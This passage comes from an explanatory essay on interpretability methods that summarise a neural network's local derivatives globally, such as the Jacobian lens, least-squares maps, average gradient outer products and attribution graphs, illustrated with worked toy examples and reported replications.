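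The consistent components were not specific to a task. Removing the heads and blocks selected for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for other tasks. The selections depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG selections for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, but selections by EAP-IG and another gradient-based method for the same task shared only 23%. A component's recurrence across examples is therefore weak evidence that it plays a task-specific role.

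Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to avoid depending on a chosen pair of prompts. They average gradients over paraphrases of the same prompt and look for directions that recur across many prompts, without using a second prompt to supply replacement activations. They take gradients with respect to the model's weights, so the scores can help rank components but do not estimate the effect of any particular activation swap.

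## From many local derivatives to a description of the whole model

If half the stimuli are bright, the V-shaped cell's slopes of 1 and −0.6 have a mean of 0.2 and a mean square of (1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.68. The mean square is the squared mean, 0.2² = 0.04, plus the variance of the slope, 0.64. The mean alone makes the cell look nearly insensitive. The mean square shows that the cell is sensitive, but not whether more light raises or lowers the response.

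Anyone who combines local derivatives into an account of a whole model has to decide what to keep.

| Summary | Result for the cell | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | 0.2 | Slopes that cancel |
| Mean squared gradient | 0.68 | Sign, and where each slope applies |
| Groups of similar inputs | 1 if x > 0, −0.6 if x < 0 | Nothing here, but variation within groups in general |
| Separate account of one input, x = −2 | −0.6 | All other inputs |

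Researchers have built methods of all four kinds for neural networks.

### The Jacobian lens

A language model keeps a vector for each token and updates it at every layer. At the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens that vector already resembles. This assumes that all layers represent a token in the same way.

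Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first translate the earlier vector with an average Jacobian. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, their matrix is

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where the average covers many prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying a vector by J(ℓ) and applying the unembedding gives a ranked list of words. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, it reduces to the logit lens if J(ℓ) is the identity matrix.

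Researchers compute J(ℓ) once and can then apply it to any new prompt. They have mostly tested whether it finds the intermediate steps of a computation. For example, to complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model may first have to work out "France", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, considers the swapping experiments the most convincing. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens direction for an intermediate word with the direction for another word, and the model's answer changed to match. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate word worked significantly better than swapping the answer itself. This is evidence against the possibility that swapping "France" worked only because its direction resembles that of "Paris". In multi-step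 arithmetic, the intermediate results appeared in successive bands of layers, in the order a person would compute them.

The reviewer repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model, with mixed results. Using the lens, the reviewer found the English word behind a foreign-language prompt and the correct spelling behind a typo. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which the reviewer thinks may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. For two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, so this result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

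*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, tested whether the J-lens and the logit lens could recover the model's own next-token prediction. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. A simple programming error is unlikely because the code passed two good checks, including a comparison of its derivatives with finite-difference estimates.

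These experiments show that a lens built from the model's own derivatives can be a poor guide to its output. They don't directly contradict the original experiments, because recovering the next token is a different task from finding an intermediate concept. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so a few unusual positions can distort the whole matrix.

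### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They compared singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, in four language models and found that those of the average looked unlike those of the individual Jacobians.

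They then worked out which directions the average favours. For a small change along a direction v, the length of J(ℓ)v is the product of three numbers:

- The magnitude is the average size of the change's effect on the final layer.
- The lag coherence is the fraction of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions in the text.
- The context coherence is the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts.

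Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. If we ignore position and treat effects as single numbers, three directions could compare as follows.

| Effect in half of the contexts | Effect in the other half | Magnitude | Context coherence | Weight in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The direction in the last row has the largest effect in every context, but the lens does not detect it. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins by saying that today is opposite day, which would change how the model has to use many other concepts.

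The theory was tested on small transformers that had to track three hidden states from partial observations. Changing how long each state lasted changed the magnitude of its effect but not the coherences. The leading directions of the lens then matched the states in the predicted order in every training run. Changing the lag coherence also produced the predicted order, except in one run at one of the two layers.

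Context coherence was harder to control. A separate signal indicated whether the model should read an observation as it stood or reversed. Coherence should have been zero for a state that was reversed half the time, but it was much higher in the transformers, although the states were still in the predicted order. These experiments are good evidence for the theory in networks where the experimenter knows the hidden states, but Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models.

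The theory also explains why a lens can find important directions that account for little of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of an activation that the lens can translate into words never made up more than 10% of the variance. Averaging Jacobians selects directions by their consistent effect on later layers, and a direction can have a large effect even if activations hardly vary along it.

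It is reasonable to hypothesize that the model is representing a word the lens ranks highly, but a word's absence is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. The reviewer similarly recommends using the lens to generate hypotheses during audits, and expects both false positives and missed concepts.

### Tangent maps and least-squares maps

A researcher could also fit a matrix directly, by collecting activations from an earlier layer and finding the linear map that best predicts the final ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares this least-squares map with the average Jacobian. The two are equal if the activations are Gaussian (by Stein's lemma) or if the later layers are linear.

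Otherwise the difference is

W − E[J] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ],

where W is the least-squares map, f is the function computed by the later layers and r(h) measures how the slope of the log density at h differs from that of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in transformers are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such values can make the average slope of a function very different from its least-squares slope. For example, suppose an activation h is 0.5 or −0.5 in 99% of cases and 20 or −20 in the other 1%, with both signs equally likely, and the next layer clips it to the range from −1 to 1. The average slope is 0.99, because the function is flat only at the rare large values. The least-squares slope is 0.105, because squared error weights those values heavily.

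| Activation | Actual output | Average slope predicts | Least squares predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 1 | 19.8 | 2.1 |

The average slope is much more accurate than least squares for typical activations and much less accurate for rare ones. Least squares has the smaller average squared error (0.21 against 3.53), but few people would choose it to describe what the layer usually does.

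Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B: the nonlinearity that no linear map can capture, and the gap between the two maps. Both shrank towards the final layer, which fits the observation that the J-lens works poorly in early layers. But their formula for the total error is flawed because it adds a squared output error to a squared difference in slopes, which have different units. The second term has to be weighted by the variance of the activations. Without this weight, the formula gives 0.99 instead of 3.53 in the clipping example.

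The two maps can also differ, even for Gaussian activations, because the final vector depends on the activations at many positions, while the lens uses only one at a time. Suppose the output is h + 2c, where c is an activation at another position. Both h and c have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the least-squares slope is 2 because a higher h usually comes with a higher c. Stein's lemma would make the maps agree only if the regression also included c.

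Both slopes are correct, but they answer different questions. If h is higher by 1 in a new prompt, we should expect the output to be higher by 2. If a researcher raises h by 1 and holds c fixed, the output rises by 1. The least-squares map is therefore the natural choice for forecasting the output on new prompts, and the average Jacobian for predicting the effects of small interventions.

The reviewer uses a similar argument to explain why the J-lens finds intermediate concepts better than the tuned lens, an older method that trains a map to match the model's final output. When a model represents the concept of basketball, a trained map also picks up whatever the model usually later computes from that concept. The reviewer argues that a Jacobian avoids this because an infinitesimal change triggers no further processing.

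This claim seems too strong. A Jacobian includes the first-order effect of every later layer. If those layers turn "sushi" into "Japan" in roughly the same way in most contexts, the average Jacobian will too. A lens that shows "Japan" at an early layer could then be showing the result of a step that only happens in later layers.

### Changing the weights or the derivatives

A plain average gives every pair of positions the same weight, but some Jacobians are much larger than others. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounted for most of the total squared size. They rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20% of Jacobians and measured how widely the correct intermediate concepts appeared across layers and positions. The average score over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1, though the score for multi-step facts hardly changed. Using only the largest 1% lowered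 the average to 16.5.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the derivatives are computed. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, the R-lens treats normalization factors and part of each gated activation as constants. It also halves the gradient through the products in the gated layers. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), this changes the gradient from [3, 2] to [1.5, 1], so that gradient times input adds up to 6, the actual output, instead of 12. The detached Jacobian reproduces a model's output exactly for one text, but the R-lens does not, because it leaves attention unmodified and averages over many texts.

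Many concepts appeared in earlier layers with the modified lens than with the J-lens. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" first appeared at layer 2 with the modified lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. This advantage was absent in the smallest models tested and generally grew with model size.

The developers also removed the lens direction for the intermediate word from the models' activations on 30 questions. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing J-lens directions. This is better evidence than the earlier readouts, because a map that carries out the missing step itself could also produce an early "Japan". It still isn't conclusive, because removing a direction that partly overlaps with "sushi" could also lower accuracy.

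The R-lens results suggest that the average Jacobian isn't necessarily the correct description just because its derivatives are exact. Reading out or deleting a concept involves a large change, for which a modified derivative may work better.

### The average outer product of gradients

Squaring the gradients before averaging prevents them from cancelling. With several inputs, the natural generalization of the mean square is the average gradient outer product,

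G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

For any unit vector v, vᵀGv is the model's mean squared slope along v, so the model is most sensitive on average along the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues.

The energy model of a complex cell, (k₁ · x)² + (k₂ · x)², has a mean gradient of zero under Gaussian noise with mean zero. If the noise has variance 1 and the filters are perpendicular and of length 1, then G = 4(k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ), which identifies the plane that contains both filters. Spike-triggered covariance finds this plane too, but it relies on average curvature, which can cancel, while G averages squared slopes, which can't. But G requires the gradient at each input, so it suits networks better than neurons.

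The matrix G discards the sign of each slope and the place where it occurs. The function 2(k₁ · x)(k₂ · x) has the same G as the energy model, but at x = k₁ the energy model outputs 1 and the product outputs 0. G therefore doesn't determine the output for a new input, or even whether a given change to the input would raise or lower the output.

For a smooth function of independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the variance that a feature causes in the output is at most the function's mean squared slope along that feature, by the Poincaré inequality. For the V-shaped cell, the output has a variance of 0.27, well below the limit of 0.68. A small value in G therefore shows that a feature has little effect on the output's variance, but a large value may come from a fine ripple that hardly changes the output.

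Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, use G to explain what networks learn. They found that a trained layer's weight matrix, multiplied by its transpose, closely tracks the G of the network with respect to that layer's inputs. They also built a learning method that fits a function that predicts from similar training examples, computes G for that function, and then uses G to redefine which examples count as similar. Repeating these steps makes the method ignore directions that don't affect its predictions.

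This method's accuracy on new data shows that G captures something useful about which directions matter. But the predictions come from the fitted function and its training examples, so their accuracy doesn't show that G alone describes the function.

### High scores for variables with no effect

Averaging over real inputs doesn't guarantee that a score describes the model's behaviour on real inputs. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from yesterday's demand x and a weekend flag h, which is 0 on weekdays and 1 at weekends:

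f(x, h) = x + 3h(1 − h).

The second term is zero for both values of the flag, so the flag never affects a forecast. The term's derivative with respect to the flag is 3 on weekdays and −3 at weekends, so the flag's mean squared gradient is 9, compared with 1 for yesterday's demand, and a ranking by G would put the flag first. The plain mean is also misleading, because with five weekdays and two weekend days it is about 1.3 for the flag and 1 for demand.

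More data would not help, because every gradient in the average describes a small change that never happens. It also would not help with the dishonest bank, whose gradient is the same for every applicant.

Switching the flag from 0 to 1 shows directly whether it changes the forecast. Shuffling the flag's values between days would give the same answer. But shuffling would not work for the bank, because changing taxes without changing income creates impossible applicants. Users of global scores should test any surprising variable near the top of the list with realistic changes before concluding that the model relies on it.

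### Groups of inputs

Grouping inputs before averaging can preserve both the sign of a slope and where it applies. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) compute an attribution for each input, treat it as a ranking of the features, and group inputs with similar rankings. They represent each group by its most central attribution and report the share of inputs it contains. They tested the method on artificial data where they knew which features mattered to each group.

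For the V-shaped cell, grouping inputs by signed gradient separates the two slopes. To use the groups on a new input, we need to know which group it belongs to. If we have to compute its gradient to find out, the groups add no information about that input beyond the gradient itself. A rule based on the input, such as "x is above 0", avoids this problem. We can then predict every response exactly from the rule, the two slopes and the fact that the output is 0 at x = 0. This includes the response at −3, where the single fitted line was far off.

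Large networks have far too many linear regions for such a complete account, so each group has to combine inputs with different gradients. The number of groups is a compromise between how readable the summary is and how well it predicts. A sensible way to choose it is to measure the prediction error on inputs not used to form the groups.

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, a recent variant of the J-lens, also uses groups. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages into a single matrix, giving each a weight that can be positive or negative.

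A negative weight can prevent cancellation. For the V-shaped cell, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 turn the slopes 1 and −0.6 into a combined slope of 0.8. This shows the cell's sensitivity, but the result is still a single linear map, so it has the wrong sign for dark spots. At x = −2 it gives −1.6, while the cell's response is 1.2. Keeping the clusters separate and choosing a matrix for each new activation would preserve the sign, but would require eight matrices per layer instead of one.

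### Attribution graphs and weights for all prompts

An attribution graph describes how a model's internal features produce its output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads one direction in the model's vectors and writes to others. Correction terms make up for the replacement's errors on that prompt.

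The remaining obstacles to a linear account are attention and normalization, so the researchers freeze both at their values for the prompt. The input to a feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, plus the contributions of the token embeddings, corrections and constants:

input to feature j = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + other terms,

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to feature j on this prompt. Each product aᵢwᵢⱼ becomes an arrow in the graph.

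Suppose a "France" feature has an activation of 5 and influences a "Paris" feature at a later position through one attention head. If the head's fixed weights give a connection of 0.5 and its attention to the earlier position is 0.8, the arrow has a strength of 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2. On another prompt, the attention might be 0.1 and the arrow's strength only 0.25, although the model's weights and the feature's activation are the same. The graph doesn't explain why the attention changed.

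The graph exactly describes the sums on its own prompt, but any prediction it gives about switching off a feature is only a hypothesis, because a large change can alter the attention and activate other features. Researchers therefore test graphs by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as expected. Successful tests support the graph for that prompt, but each new prompt needs a new graph.

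We can also compute connections that hold for all prompts. If one feature writes the vector d and a later feature reads the direction e, the direct connection between them is e · d. This number depends only on the weights, so it seems to provide the description of the whole function that the graphs lack.

Nearly every pair of features has a nonzero connection. A model with vectors of 4,096 numbers may have a million features, far too many to be mutually perpendicular. Two random vectors of length 1 in that space typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size. Among a million random connections to one feature, around 1,400 would exceed 0.05 in size by chance. Many of these connections link features that are never active on the same text, such as one for French grammar and another for an error in computer code, so they have no effect. The list of strongest connections can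 therefore consist largely of irrelevant ones. It also omits influences that pass through attention, which would need a separate set of weights for each head.

Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of the irrelevant ones. A connection of 0.3 between features that never occur together gets a weighted strength of zero, while a connection of 0.1 between features that often do keeps most of its value. The result is easier to read, but like a neuron's linear receptive field, it depends on the inputs the researcher chose as well as on the model. A text that brings two rarely paired features together could make a discarded connection matter.
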